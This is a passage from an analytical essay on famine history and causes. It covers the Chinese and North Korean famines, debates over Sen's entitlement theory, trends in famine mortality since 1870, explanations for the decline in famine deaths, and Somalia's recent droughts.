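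Justin Lin and Dennis Yang tested the effects of food supply and entitlements together in *Food Availability, Entitlements and the Chinese Famine of 1959–61* (2000). They compared provincial death rates before, during and after the famine with grain output per person and the share of people living in the countryside, who had no right to urban rations. Both factors contributed significantly to the rise in deaths.

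In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared report that rural death rates during the famine were higher in places that produced more food per person, a pattern that did not appear in other years. They blame the procurement system, which set quotas according to expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust when the crop failed.

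An example shows how this could happen. Suppose two regions have equal populations, and the state expects harvests of 150 and 100. To leave each region with 80, it sets quotas of 70 and 20. Then both harvests come in a fifth below expectations, at 120 and 80. If officials still collect the full quotas, the more productive region keeps 50 and the less productive one 60.

Meng, Qian and Yared also calculate that villages kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, so deaths on that scale required very unequal shares among villages. This is probably truer of 1959 than of 1960. Basil Ashton and colleagues, in *Famine in China, 1958–61* (1984), estimate that China's average food supply was roughly 1,800 kcal a day in 1959 and 1,500 in 1960. If those estimates are right, better sharing could have prevented most of the deaths in 1959, but by 1960 even equal shares would have left everyone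 badly underfed. China needed more food by then and began importing grain on a large scale in 1961.

### North Korea in the 1990s

North Korea had a national food shortage, and its government would not let people or trade respond to it. The collapse of the Soviet Union ended North Korea's supplies of cheap fuel and fertiliser, harvests shrank, and severe floods followed in 1995 and 1996. Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West (2001) estimated 600,000 to one million excess deaths. Thomas Spoorenberg and Daniel Schwekendiek (2012) later used census data to estimate 240,000 to 420,000.

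Well over half of North Korea's population depended on state grain rations. The ration was their entitlement, and it failed when the state had too little grain to distribute. People could not legally move in search of food or trade it freely. Industrial cities in the north-east, far from the main farmland, suffered most. Andrew Natsios, a former US aid official, argued in *The Great North Korean Famine* (2001) that the government had stopped sending these cities grain.

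North Korea's food shortage was partly a matter of choice even though its borders were closed, because plenty of grain was for sale on the world market. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland found in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that the government cut commercial food imports as foreign aid arrived, and so used much of the aid to save money instead of to increase supply. They argue that it could have avoided the famine by continuing to buy food abroad.

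### Objections to the theory itself

Some critics complain that Sen's theory merely restates what it should explain. Bowbrick says that the people who die in a famine are obviously those who cannot afford food, and that economists have known this since Adam Smith. If every starving person has by definition suffered an entitlement failure, no famine could count against the theory.

Sen defends entitlement as a framework for analysing famines rather than a single hypothesis about what causes them. Evidence could still contradict its general claim, for instance if people starved because they refused unfamiliar food they could afford, or because looters took their property. But Sen expects most famines to fit, and thinks the framework is useful mainly for working out whose entitlements failed and how. On this reading, a crop failure is one way entitlements can fail. Sen counts the Ethiopian and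 Sahelian famines of the 1970s as cases where a fall in supply was extremely important.

This answers the complaint, but it is also a concession, because a framework that allows for every cause cannot show that distribution matters more than production. Only the case histories can show that, which is why the dispute over Bengal's rice statistics matters. The framework does improve investigators' questions, since anyone who uses it has to find out who lost work, what the wage would buy and who held the stocks. Officials in Calcutta in 1943 asked these things too late.

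Disease is another weak point in Sen's argument, since his condition describes starvation but most famine victims die of infections. The anthropologist Alex de Waal, who studied famine in Darfur, argued that people there died because of unhealthy conditions during migration, not starvation. Ravallion replies that the two causes are connected, because people migrate when they have lost access to food, and hunger makes infections deadlier. De Waal and others also observed that families sometimes go hungry to avoid selling animals or tools. Ravallion thinks this fits the theory too, because a family may eat less now to avoid starving later.

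Violence is a more serious problem for Sen's approach, because entitlements are legal claims. Sen admits that the approach works badly where people lose food through looting, as when soldiers carried off grain in Szechwan, China, in 1925. Ravallion reviewed the evidence in 1996 and concluded that property law usually survives a famine, with Somalia in the early 1990s as a clear exception. That judgement looks weaker now, after famines in which armies blocked roads and burned crops. In another Chinese case, the state itself took the grain legally, which raises a different difficulty. One can call this an entitlement failure, but the term obscures that it was a deliberate decision.

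### What a steady food supply does not guarantee

Bangladesh is the best evidence that a famine can happen without a fall in food supply. But supply that has not fallen may still be too low. Bangladesh's 450 g of grain per person per day contained only about 1,600 kcal, and few people had much else to eat. Bengal in 1943 had hardly any margin even after a good harvest. None of the famines Sen studied happened in a country where average supply was comfortably above need, and a country with more to spare could have absorbed the same price shock with fewer deaths.

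Sen's cases therefore do not show that producing more food would have been useless. When average supply is this close to need, production and distribution can both be binding constraints.

A large fall in supply does not have to cause a famine either. Ravallion cites figures for 1983–84, when food output in Ethiopia and Sudan was 11% and 13% below its level a few years earlier and both countries had severe famines. Cape Verde and Zimbabwe lost around 40% of their food output at the same time, but their death rates fell. Zimbabwe's government gave out free maize, while Cape Verde's government sold food aid in shops and used the proceeds to pay people for public works.

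## Whether famines have become rarer since 1980

Since about 1980, famines have become far less deadly, and those set off by natural disasters have nearly vanished, but famines overall have not become much rarer. Whether writers describe famine as disappearing or persistent usually depends on whether they count deaths or famines.

Nearly all the long-run figures come from one catalogue compiled by the World Peace Foundation, a Tufts University research institute directed by Alex de Waal. It covers great famines since 1870, meaning those with at least 100,000 excess deaths. It includes sieges, genocide by starvation and long emergencies in collapsed states, but leaves out deaths from direct violence, according to *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (de Waal, Hatton and Krifcher, 2025).

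### Four measures of the same record

The catalogue can be used to measure how common famine is in four ways: the number of new great famines, the share of years with at least one under way, the number of deaths, and deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*, about five great famines began per decade from 1870 to the mid-twentieth century, and about four per decade since. Deaths fell far more, from about 130 million between 1870 and 1970 to fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022.

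The table adds up the entries in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) for three periods. Its death rates use an approximate average world population for each period.

| Measure | 1870–1949 | 1950–1979 | 1980–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New great famines per decade | 6.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Years with a great famine under way | 76% | 57% | 84% |
| Deaths per decade | 11.8 million | 13.6 million | 1.2 million |
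| Deaths per decade without China's 1958–62 famine | 11.8 million | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Deaths per 100,000 people per year | about 65 | about 40 | about 2 |
| Famines with at least a million deaths | 28 | 4 | 0 |

The pre-1950 figure of 6.8 famines per decade is higher than the foundation's own figure of five, probably because the catalogue splits some famines into several entries. Eight entries cover famines in Poland and the Soviet Union that began between 1939 and 1941, and three cover the Soviet Union in 1931–33. Counting each group as one famine lowers the rate to 5.6. The world wars also account for much of the later drop. Of the 54 famines before 1950, 25 began in the 1910s or the 1940s, and the other six decades averaged 4.8 each.

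A great famine was under way somewhere in 38 of the 45 years from 1980 to 2024 (84%), a larger share than before 1950. This overstates how bad the recent record is, because a few recent entries are very long. The entry for the Democratic Republic of Congo spreads 290,000 deaths over ten years, and the entry for Syria spreads 268,000 over twelve. Without those two entries, the share is 69%, a little below the level before 1950.

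Famine deaths per decade have fallen by about nine-tenths since the period before 1950, but outside China most of the fall came around 1950, not 1980. The largest famines stopped around 1980. China, Biafra, Bangladesh and Cambodia each lost at least a million people to famine between 1950 and 1979. No famine since then has reached a million deaths in the catalogue, although the highest credible estimate for Ethiopia in 1983–85 does.

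### Why the same data support two accounts

Our World in Data (2025) reports a sharp decline in famine deaths, from commonly over 10 million a decade in the late 1800s and the first half of the 1900s to one to two million a decade now. Our World in Data (2017) originally compiled its own list of famines but now uses the foundation's catalogue, so its figures don't independently confirm the foundation's. The two accounts differ because Our World in Data's main charts show deaths and death rates, while the foundation's essay begins with the number of famines.

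Even the foundation's publications describe that number differently. The annex reports a decline over the last 100 years, while the essay calls the number "fairly stable". Both descriptions fit the table, because a 100-year comparison includes the famines of the Second World War, and a comparison starting in 1950 shows no decline.

Because the world's population has grown, the risk of dying in a famine has fallen even more than the number of deaths. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Famine Data Matters!* (2025), the risk of dying in a great famine has exceeded 1% in only two decades since 1870. Since 1980 it has averaged about 0.02% per decade, or roughly one person in 5,000.

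The foundation labels its chart of death rates "famine areas", but the rates make sense only if they are calculated using the world's population. The chart peaks just above 500 deaths per 100,000 during China's famine, whereas thirty million deaths over three years in a country of about 650 million people would be about 1,500 per 100,000 a year.

### A fixed threshold in a growing population

As populations grow, a famine can reach 100,000 deaths by killing a smaller share of people. In 1900, when the world had about 1.7 billion people, that many deaths were about 6 per 100,000, compared with 1.2 per 100,000 today. A famine that kills 3% of a region's people causes 60,000 deaths in a region of 2 million, which is too few for the catalogue, but 240,000 in a region of 8 million, which is enough. The number of great famines can therefore hold steady while each person's risk falls.

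Raising the threshold in line with world population, from 100,000 deaths in 1900 to about 490,000 today, corrects for this. Nearly all the famines before 1950 still qualify. Of the 18 since 1980, only those in Mozambique, Ethiopia (1983–85) and the Central African Republic clearly do. North Korea's falls just short, and the toll of Sudan's current famine is too uncertain to classify. By this standard, the number of famines per decade has fallen by about 90%, similar to the fall in deaths.

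Scaling the threshold to population is debatable, though, because growth in India's population does not make a famine that kills 200,000 people in Darfur a smaller disaster. The scaled threshold is better for judging how much danger the average person faces, and the fixed one is better for judging how often disasters of a given size occur.

Any threshold based on total deaths also leaves out small but severe famines. The main catalogue omits the 1980 famine in Karamoja, Uganda, which killed 20,000 to 50,000 people, up to 21% of the population. According to the annex, the compilers chose a threshold of 100,000 deaths mainly to keep the work manageable, since a threshold of 10,000 would have meant many times more entries. Without a comparable record of smaller famines, nobody can say with much confidence whether they have become rarer.

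### How one famine shapes the totals

China's Great Leap famine accounts for 36 million of the catalogue's 140 million deaths. Bell and de Waal note in *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* (2026) that this is more than the 27 million who died in all the famines of the Second World War and its aftermath. Spread evenly over 1958–62, the Great Leap deaths add about 14 million to the 1950s total and 22 million to the 1960s total. Without them, the catalogue would show about 100,000 famine deaths in the 1950s and under a million in the 1960s, fewer than in any earlier decade it covers.

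Decade totals therefore depend partly on how compilers divide the deaths from a famine that spans two decades. Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) spreads most famines' deaths evenly over their years but uses yearly figures for the Great Leap famine. The starting point matters even more. A chart that begins in 1955 shows a steep fall in famine deaths, while one that begins in 1965 shows low totals throughout, with a rise in the 1970s.

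China's famine is the largest of several enormous ones, and the five deadliest in the catalogue account for nearly half of all the deaths. The second deadliest killed 10 million people in northern China in 1928–30, a few years after relief had held deaths in much the same region to half a million. Drought and locusts struck in 1928–30 as well, but by then war had wrecked the government's capacity to respond. Because a handful of famines caused so many of the deaths, 45 years without one on that scale is weaker evidence of safety than the fall in deaths suggests.

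### How uncertain the death tolls are

Death toll estimates for a single famine often differ several-fold. Wilson (2022) puts the Great Leap famine's toll between 15 and 50 million. The foundation raised its own figure from 25 to 36 million when it switched from the lowest credible estimate to the most credible one. For Biafra, the region that tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967, credible estimates run from 600,000 to 2 million, and the catalogue lists 1.3 million. It lists 1.5 million for Bangladesh in 1974, a famine that would not be in the catalogue at all at the official toll of 26,000.

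Revisions to the catalogue have greatly changed the death totals for some decades. *Armed Conflict and the Challenge of Hunger* (de Waal, 2015) contains an earlier version that had 106 great famines and showed 27 million deaths in 1900–09, the highest total for any decade of the century. The current version has 81 famines and only about 3 million deaths in that decade. The compilers also removed a famine that had supposedly killed 2 million people in Hunan in 1929, after finding that earlier writers had probably confused Hunan with the northern province of Henan.

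Famine deaths have fallen even after allowing for all this uncertainty. The largest dispute over a recent famine concerns the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the catalogue lists 290,000 deaths and other estimates run as high as 5.4 million. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many people would have died anyway. Using the highest estimate would double the total since 1980, to about 10 million, but deaths per decade would still be a fifth of their level before 1950.

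Errors in the older figures probably run in both directions. People who lived through a famine tended to overestimate deaths, and later demographic work usually lowers their figures. But many early famines left no record, especially in sub-Saharan Africa, for which the annex finds very little information from the nineteenth century. These missing famines make the past look safer than it was, so the number of famines may have fallen more than the catalogue shows.

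### From Asia and Europe to Africa and the Middle East

Between 1870 and 1950, Asia had a great famine under way in about 60% of years and Africa in about a third. Since 1950 the figures have been about 35% for Asia and nearly two-thirds for Africa. Europe has had no great famine since the 1940s, and the Americas have had none since the late nineteenth century. Some of the rise in Africa may come from better records, but the fall elsewhere is not in doubt.

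Of the 18 great famines since 1980, 15 were in Africa, two in the Middle East (Syria and Yemen) and one in North Korea. China accounts for much of the fall in famine deaths worldwide. It lost about 67 million people to great famines between 1870 and 1975, nearly half the world total, and has had none since.

### The rise in deaths since 2020

Famine deaths reached their lowest level in the 2000s, at about 50,000 a year if deaths are spread evenly over each famine's duration. They rose to about 110,000 a year in the 2010s and about 270,000 a year in 2020–23. Even the latest figure is less than a quarter of the average before 1950, although the world has more than four times as many people.

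The size of the latest increase depends heavily on one country. The catalogue attributes 553,000 deaths in 2020–23 to the Central African Republic, roughly a tenth of its population and about half of all famine deaths in those years. The foundation marks this figure as provisional, and the annex notes that no area of the country met the IPC's criteria for famine. Without these deaths, the 2020–23 total comes to about 135,000 a year, only slightly more than in the 2010s. The increase since the 2000s is much better established because it also rests on separate famines in Somalia, South Sudan, Nigeria, Yemen and Ethiopia.

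Later deaths are harder to count. The catalogue records at least 100,000 deaths from Sudan's famine in 2023–24, and the war there has continued. The IPC's record also shows a recent increase, although it uses different criteria. Khorsandi, in *WFP Global Outlook*, lists five famines confirmed since 2001: Somalia's in 2011, South Sudan's in 2017 and 2020, Sudan's from 2024 onwards and Gaza's in August 2025. The last two overlapped in 2025, the first time this century that two confirmed famines were under way at once. In October 2026, allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) carried an IPC alert of growing famine risk in Darfur and Kordofan. In two camps for displaced people, 38% and 30.8% of children were acutely malnourished, both above the 30% threshold for famine.

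In *Though Global Food Security Improves, Famines Are More Numerous* (2025), de Waal compared recent famines with two international indices of hunger and food security. Scores had improved in most countries since the 2000s, while the number of famines had grown. A worldwide food shortage is therefore unlikely to explain the increase, though local shortages could have contributed.

### Famines set off by natural disasters

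De Waal and Bell, in *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* (2026), sort 68 of the catalogue's famines by their immediate trigger. Armed conflict set off 36, drought and other natural causes 16, government policy 11 and genocide five. Natural triggers predominated before the First World War. They date the last famines set off by drought to the 1980s.

"Nearly vanished" is safer than "vanished" because the classification involves judgement. The foundation's table lists drought first among the causes of Somalia's 2011–12 famine, which killed about 258,000 people, and floods first for North Korea's in the 1990s. Going by the first cause listed, natural events set off five of the nine great famines between 1950 and 1979 but only four of the 18 since 1980, and none since Somalia's. Drought still contributes to famines that war sets off, such as Mozambique's in 1981–85, where the table lists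 it after counterinsurgency and looting by rebels.

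## Why famines kill fewer people than they used to

Larger harvests are one of at least seven explanations that researchers give for the fall in famine deaths. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today?* also lists better health, less poverty, the spread of democracy and a smaller share of young children, who usually account for half to two-thirds of excess deaths in a famine. Historians add railways, organised relief, and the end of forced collectivisation and of wars as large as the Second World War. A big enough crop failure could undo much of the progress if larger harvests caused most of the decline, but wars and aid cuts are the greater danger if relief and peace caused most of it.

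### More food

When a country grows more food per person, its poorest people can usually lose a little more before they starve, and it can store the surplus. Stores matter because a single bad harvest rarely causes a famine. Ó Gráda points out in *Making Famine History* (2007) that the worst famines in history followed two or more harvest failures in a row, as in Ireland, where blight struck the potato crop in both 1845 and 1846.

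India's experience shows how grain reserves can limit the harm from drought. In 1965–66 and 1966–67, its grain harvests were nearly 20% below the average of the previous five years. The government had almost no reserves and had to import huge amounts of grain. In 1979–80, drought cut output in northern India by about 30%, but by then new crop varieties had raised yields and the government held large stocks. It used them to hold prices down and to pay people on public works, and the country avoided a serious crisis.

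India's history shows that famines can become rare without more food per person. According to official statistics, grain output per person fell by about a third between the mid-1890s and the mid-1940s, yet large famines almost stopped after 1900, with the major exception of Bengal in 1943. Some economists distrust these figures and think output kept ahead of population until about 1920, but they agree that it fell behind afterwards. After independence in 1947, harvests grew slightly faster than population. The government used the gain mainly to cut imports and fill its stores, so the grain available per person was about the same in 1985 as in 1961.

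### Higher incomes and the $1,100 line

If food prices double, a household that spends a fifth of its income on food can still buy the same amount by cutting its other spending by a quarter. A labourer who spends most of a wage on food would need more than the whole wage to do so. Richer governments can also buy grain abroad and pay for relief.

de Waal and Bell compared the great famines with GDP per head, a country's yearly output divided by its population. All 16 famines that natural causes set off struck countries below about $1,100 a head in 2011 dollars, and the last of them came in the 1980s. Almost every country is now above that line. The exceptions they name are Somalia (about $650), Yemen ($350) and South Sudan ($250). In the World Peace Foundation's *War Famines*, they treat the line as a real threshold, above which drought or economic trouble alone no longer causes a great famine.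 A war can push a country back below it, as they say happened in Syria and Yemen.

The evidence for an exact income threshold is weak. The line is just above the richest of the 16 cases, so all 16 necessarily fall below it. A proper test would set the line first and then count droughts, including those that did not lead to famine. De Waal and Bell plotted only famines, so their chart cannot show how many poor countries got through a drought without one. Until the middle of the twentieth century, most people in Asia and Africa lived in very poor countries, so most severe droughts there would have struck countries below the line whether or not income affected famine risk. The chart also omits eleven early famines because nobody has estimated GDP for the places where they occurred. This omission probably matters less, since most of those places were surely poor too.

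The income figures may also be in different units. South Sudan's $250 a year is 68 cents a day, which could hardly keep people alive if it measured what money buys locally. It looks like a figure at market exchange rates, while long-run historical series usually adjust for local prices, which can double or triple a poor country's figure. In 2015, when Ethiopia survived a severe drought, its GDP per head was roughly $600 at market rates and $1,500 after adjustment, so whether it was above the line depends on the measure.

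Some very poor countries have also escaped mass death. Niger lost up to a third of its people in the famine of 1931. In 2005 it was probably the poorest economy in the world, but its food crisis that year was tiny by comparison. Malawi's in 2002 killed fewer than a thousand people. Ó Gráda credits better communications and international relief. Higher incomes have also not always protected people from famine caused by war or their own governments. The western Netherlands starved in 1944–45 although its productivity was four times that of Niger or Malawi in the 2000s, and the Soviet Union in 1931–33 had about three times the GDP per head of Africa's most famine-prone countries. Higher incomes probably explain much of the decline in famines that begin with drought, but the $1,100 figure is at best a rough marker.

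### Railways and trade

Adam Smith thought free trade in grain would keep a drought from becoming a famine, because merchants would bring food in from elsewhere. Mahatma Gandhi argued that railways had made famines more frequent by carrying the grain villagers sold to whichever market paid most.

Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, tested these views on 125 districts of British India between 1875 and 1919. From a historian's catalogue of Indian famines, they gave each district a yearly score from 0 (no scarcity) to 3 (severe famine). They then estimated

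F = α + β + γ₁ · rain + γ₂ · rail + γ₃ · (rain × rail),

where F is the underlying severity of famine, α is a constant for each district, β is a constant for each year, and rail is 1 once a line has reached the district and 0 before. If dry years cause famine, γ₁ is negative. If railways weaken that link, γ₃ is positive.

With rain in metres, the coefficient on rain (γ₁) was −2.22 and the coefficient on rain interacted with railway access (γ₃) was +1.86. In a district without a railway, 30 cm less rain in a year roughly doubled the odds of a worse famine score. Once the railway had arrived, the same shortfall raised the odds by only about 11%. Allowing the effect of rain to change steadily over time barely changed the result.

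Burgess and Donaldson (2012), in *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?*, traced how railways reduced the effect of drought on food prices and deaths, using prices of 17 crops in 239 districts. Before the railway, about 60 cm less rain on a crop raised its local price by roughly 30%. Afterwards, the same shortfall raised it by less than 1%. Deaths rose in dry years before the railway but hardly did afterwards. Deaths from plague, smallpox and accidents, which famine should not much affect, did not vary with rainfall before or after.

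In *Railroads and the Raj*, Donaldson found that completed railway lines raised farm incomes by 18%, while lines the government had approved and surveyed but never built had no effect. This suggests that the gains were not just a result of railways going to districts that were improving anyway.

Burgess and Donaldson's results do not show that railways made famine rarer overall. When they left out the interaction between rain and railways, the average effect of a railway was to make famine slightly more severe, but this effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that a railway spreads a shortage as well as relieving it. In their price data, a district's prices began to respond to rain in neighbouring districts once a line connected them. Such a connection helps when crops fail in one district but not in its neighbours, but it offers little protection when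 they fail nearly everywhere. Crops failed that widely in India in 1896–97, and prices rose across the whole country while grain exports continued.

Sweeney, in *Indian Railways and Famine 1875-1914*, also questions how well the railways worked against famine, given their cost. British officials saw famine as a problem of distribution and spent far more on railways than on irrigation. The Environment & Society Portal's *Infrastructure and railroads* gives £226 million for railways and £24 million for irrigation in 1902, presumably as running totals. India's record therefore cannot show how many lives the government would have saved by spending the railway money on growing more food.

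Drought killed far fewer people in northern China in the early 1920s, when relief could travel by rail, than in the 1870s, which is consistent with the evidence from India. But this compares only two events, and nobody could count the deaths precisely in the 1870s. The railways also didn't prevent the much deadlier famine of 1928–30, when the region was at war.

Roads and railways also help only if traders are free to use them. In Botswana in the early 1980s, drought raised the average price of maize meal by about a third, but prices in 18 markets stayed as close together as before, which suggests that grain was moving to where it was scarce. In Kenya in 1984, the average price nearly doubled, and the spread between 18 markets grew almost sixfold. Even where markets are well connected, people without money cannot buy food. Ó Gráda found that Irish grain markets worked about as well during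 the famine of the 1840s as in normal years.

### Elections and a free press

Amartya Sen wrote in 1999 that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". Voters can punish a government that lets people starve, and a free press makes it hard for officials to hide or overlook a crisis. The main example is independent India, and much of the argument has relied on two droughts there.

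In the state of Bihar, then home to more than 50 million people, the 1966–67 grain harvest was only about 54% of its level in the early 1960s. The government imported grain, opened relief works and gave free food to people who could not work. Officially nobody starved, and starvation deaths seem to have been few, but people went badly hungry and lost much of their livestock. Disease may have killed many more people than starvation did. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, calls the crisis a famine and objects that Sen's argument relies partly on assumptions about what motivates people.

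Maharashtra in 1972–73 is a better case for Sen. The state, which also had more than 50 million people, had three droughts in a row. At the peak, five million people earned cash on public works. The government banned private grain trade between states and promised to supply wheat, but it could not deliver enough. Illegal traders, whom officials mostly tolerated, brought in much of the rest. People ate much less than usual, but the shortfall was spread fairly evenly across social groups, and there is little evidence of severe nutritional damage. Over the 1960s and early 1970s, grain output per person had been no better in Maharashtra than in the Sahel, where drought led to famine in the same years.

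The death toll in Maharashtra is disputed. Ó Gráda cites an estimate of 130,000 famine deaths, while Our World in Data notes that some researchers doubt there were any excess deaths. If the estimate is right, Maharashtra passed the threshold for a great famine and is an exception to Sen's rule. Other proposed exceptions are weaker. Ireland in the 1840s had a free press, but few people could vote. Sudan in 1988 counts as a democracy on one widely used index, but the famine struck the south, where most constituencies had been unable to vote in the 1986 election.

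Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2007) argue that an elected government can still gain votes by letting a small minority starve and spending the money on others. They found that some smaller drought disasters occurred in democracies, but that democracies had fewer famine deaths and used food aid better. Ó Gráda also points to a study of Kalahandi, a poor district in the Indian state of Orissa, where newspapers reported starvation deaths but widespread malnutrition continued. Chronic hunger rarely makes news the way a sudden famine does.

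Democracy cannot explain most of the worldwide decline. India's last great peacetime famine came some 40 years before independence, and China has had none since the early 1960s despite never holding competitive national elections. Unelected rulers can also have reason to fear famine. In Ethiopia, anger over the 1973 famine helped bring down Emperor Haile Selassie, and the famine of the 1980s weakened the military regime that replaced him. The Cipher Brief's *Has Ethiopia Turned a Corner?* argues that the next government had this history in mind when drought returned in 2015.

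### Early warning and relief

India's colonial government wrote rules for famine relief, the Famine Codes, in the 1880s. The codes described how to recognise a famine and required officials to offer paid work to anyone who came and free food to those too weak to work. Few crop failures became famines between 1880 and 1896. The codes failed in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, partly because wages on relief works were too low to live on. Officials never put the codes into effect during the Bengal famine of 1943.

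Warnings help only if someone pays for a response. A US-funded early warning network had listed Niger as needing urgent attention before the end of 2004. The UN's World Food Programme warned of a crisis in March 2005 but attracted no donors. Television pictures of the crisis appeared in July, and large amounts of food arrived in August.

Ethiopia had two severe droughts 30 years apart, in the 1980s and in 2015. During the first, the military regime was fighting rebels. It banned the movement of grain between regions and obstructed aid. More than half a million people died, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Ethiopia drought not full-scale disaster, benefitting political stability*, which quotes an aid official who thought that displacement did more harm than the drought. In 2015 rain failed again across the centre and east. PreventionWeb's *Science summary* estimates that a drought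 this severe comes once every few hundred years in the worst-hit areas. That December, the US-funded FEWS NET (2015) warned that at least 15 million people would need help.

| | 1984–85 | 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cereal output per person | 123 kg, then 91 kg the next year | about 240 kg just before the drought |
| War | Civil war in the north | No war on that scale |
| Grain trade between regions | Bans and roadblocks | Mostly open |
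| Support for the poor | Government obstructed aid | About 8 million people in a permanent safety-net scheme, and food aid for millions more |
| Outcome | More than 500,000 deaths | No famine |

*Impact of Ethiopia's 2015 drought on child undernutrition* (Hirvonen, Sohnesen and Bundervoet, 2018) compared the height and weight of children under five in 2014 and 2016, in places the drought hit and places it missed. Children in drought areas did not become measurably shorter for their age or thinner than the others. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect, and the survey could not measure children who had died. Meanwhile, the share of households receiving free food or cash rose from 5% to 12%, with most of the increase in the drought areas.

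In districts without main roads, the drought did raise the share of children too short for their age, by about 13 percentage points. This fits the idea that food could not reach these districts. However, children there also became heavier for their height, which is hard to explain, so the authors treat the result with caution.

Ethiopia's success in 2015 was partly due to higher food production. Dorosh and Rashid report in *Ethiopia's 2015 drought* that cereal output nearly quadrupled between 1994–95 and 2014–15, after heavy spending on seeds, fertiliser and roads. The national grain harvest fell by only 1.3% in 2015, because the main growing regions in the west and centre held up while output dropped by 66% in the dry region of Afar. Relief efforts therefore had to move food from places that had it to places that did not. In 1985, Ethiopia had far less food to move, and its government was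 not trying to get it to the places that needed it.

### Infectious disease

Because infections such as measles, diarrhoea and malaria cause most famine deaths, the same food shortage kills fewer people when health care improves. Alex de Waal, cited by Our World in Data, thinks better health may be the largest single reason for the decline in famine deaths. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Drivers and Triggers of Famine* tallies the causes that scholars gave for 83 great famines and lists disease among the four most common, ahead of economic crises.

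If a food shortage triples the death rate for a year, a population that normally loses 40 people per 1,000 a year will have 80 excess deaths per 1,000, while one that normally loses 10 will have 20. If vaccines, clean water and oral rehydration (a cheap treatment for diarrhoea) lower the normal rate from 40 to 10, they could therefore cut famine deaths by three-quarters without any extra food. Actual famines do not multiply death rates this neatly, but a lower normal death rate still means fewer famine deaths.

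The siege of Leningrad was the opposite case. About 800,000 people died, mostly of starvation, and the main infectious diseases killed fewer people in 1941 than in 1940. The city had kept some of its sanitation working, so food was the binding constraint. By contrast, in a displaced people's camp with no vaccines or clean water, an extra nurse may save more lives than an extra tonne of grain. Health care can therefore be a binding constraint, alongside production and distribution.

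India shows that a country can end famines and still have high mortality. In an article for History Reclaimed, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy links the end of famines in India's dry regions to a lasting drop in the death rate, from 42–50 per 1,000 in 1911–21 to 25 in 1941–51. Hickel replies in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule* that death rates were higher on average in the 1900s and 1910s than in the 1880s, even though the great famines had mostly stopped. Other causes of death, many of them epidemics, must therefore have outweighed any immediate gain from the decline in famines.

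### The end of collectivisation and of the largest wars

The twentieth century's deadliest famines occurred when the Soviet and Chinese states merged family farms into collectives and took their grain, and when the two world wars destroyed harvests, cut off trade and starved cities under siege. China's Great Leap famine and the famines of the Second World War and its aftermath account for about 63 million of the catalogue's 140 million deaths since 1870, or 45%. The end of these famines would have cut the toll by that much even if harvests, incomes and roads had not improved.

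The Soviet famine of 1946–47 shows how much the death toll from a poor harvest can depend on policy. The 1946 harvest was a sixth smaller than the already poor harvest of 1945, and 1.2 million people died. According to Ó Gráda, the economist Michael Ellman concluded that the government could have prevented all or most of the deaths by taking less grain from farmers and stopping exports.

This improvement may not last. The World Peace Foundation finds that about one in ten wars since 1950 has led to a great famine, and that great famines since 1980 have killed roughly as many people as fighting has. Forced collectivisation on the old scale looks unlikely to return. But another very large war remains possible, and no trend in food output or income would make it less deadly.

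### Can the record separate the causes?

Only the Indian railway studies come close to isolating one cause, because lines reached different districts in different years. The evidence for most other explanations is a comparison of a few cases or a worldwide trend. Harvests, incomes, trade and vaccination all rose in the second half of the twentieth century, and their effects multiply. Suppose famine deaths equal the number of people exposed to a shock, times the share who lose access to food, times the chance that each of them dies. Halving all three cuts deaths by 87.5%, and reversing any one of those improvements would double the remaining deaths. There is therefore no single way to divide the decline into percentages caused by each factor.

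Those who put production first argue that larger harvests made the other changes possible. Relief depends on grain being grown somewhere, and cheaper food leaves families with money for other things, which helps to pay for roads, clinics and schools. In 1966–67 India relied on surplus grain from other countries, mostly American wheat, but by 1979 it was relying on its own surplus. Ó Gráda also finds little evidence of famines without any fall in food supply, and suspects that modern scholars underrate the role of such falls.

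One counterargument is that preventing famine required a food surplus, but a surplus was seldom what was missing. Famines became rare in India while food output per person was flat or falling. The Soviet Union and China exported grain while their people starved, and Ethiopia's government restricted the movement of grain in the 1980s, when some regions had more than others. In these three countries, the available food could have saved many people.

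This reply is convincing when crops fail in one region while others still have food to send, which is the kind of shock the record contains. But crops failed across much of India at once in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1965–67. In the first two crises the government neither stopped exports nor bought grain abroad, and famine followed despite the railways. In 1965–67 foreign grain arrived in time, but this depended on distant harvests that the drought had not affected.

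## Drought, war and aid in recent famines

Comparing famines across countries and centuries makes it hard to separate the effects of harvests, incomes and governments. Somalia allows a closer comparison, because severe drought has struck it three times since 2010 while it stayed poor and at war. The first led to a famine that killed about a quarter of a million people, and the other two killed tens of thousands each.

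### Somalia's three droughts

Somalia has two rainy seasons, from April to June and from October to December, and drought usually becomes severe when two or more in a row are poor. Imports supply 60–70% of the country's food, according to FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026). But farming families in the south depend on their own sorghum and maize and on wages from harvesting other people's crops. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, has held much of the southern countryside since the late 2000s.

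Shinn (2013) reports that the 2010–11 drought was part of the driest period in the eastern Horn of Africa for 60 years, and that southern Somalia had its poorest harvests since the famine of 1992–93. In the Bay region, the price of red sorghum rose 240% in the year to June 2011, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. Warsame, Frison and Checchi (2023), in *Drought, armed conflict and population mortality in Somalia, 2014–2018*, note that in most regions the amount of cereal a labourer could buy with a day's wage fell below 10,000 kcal, the level below which deaths had been found to rise steeply. A household of five or six needs about that much a day, so a family with one earner could not eat properly even if it spent the whole wage on cereal.

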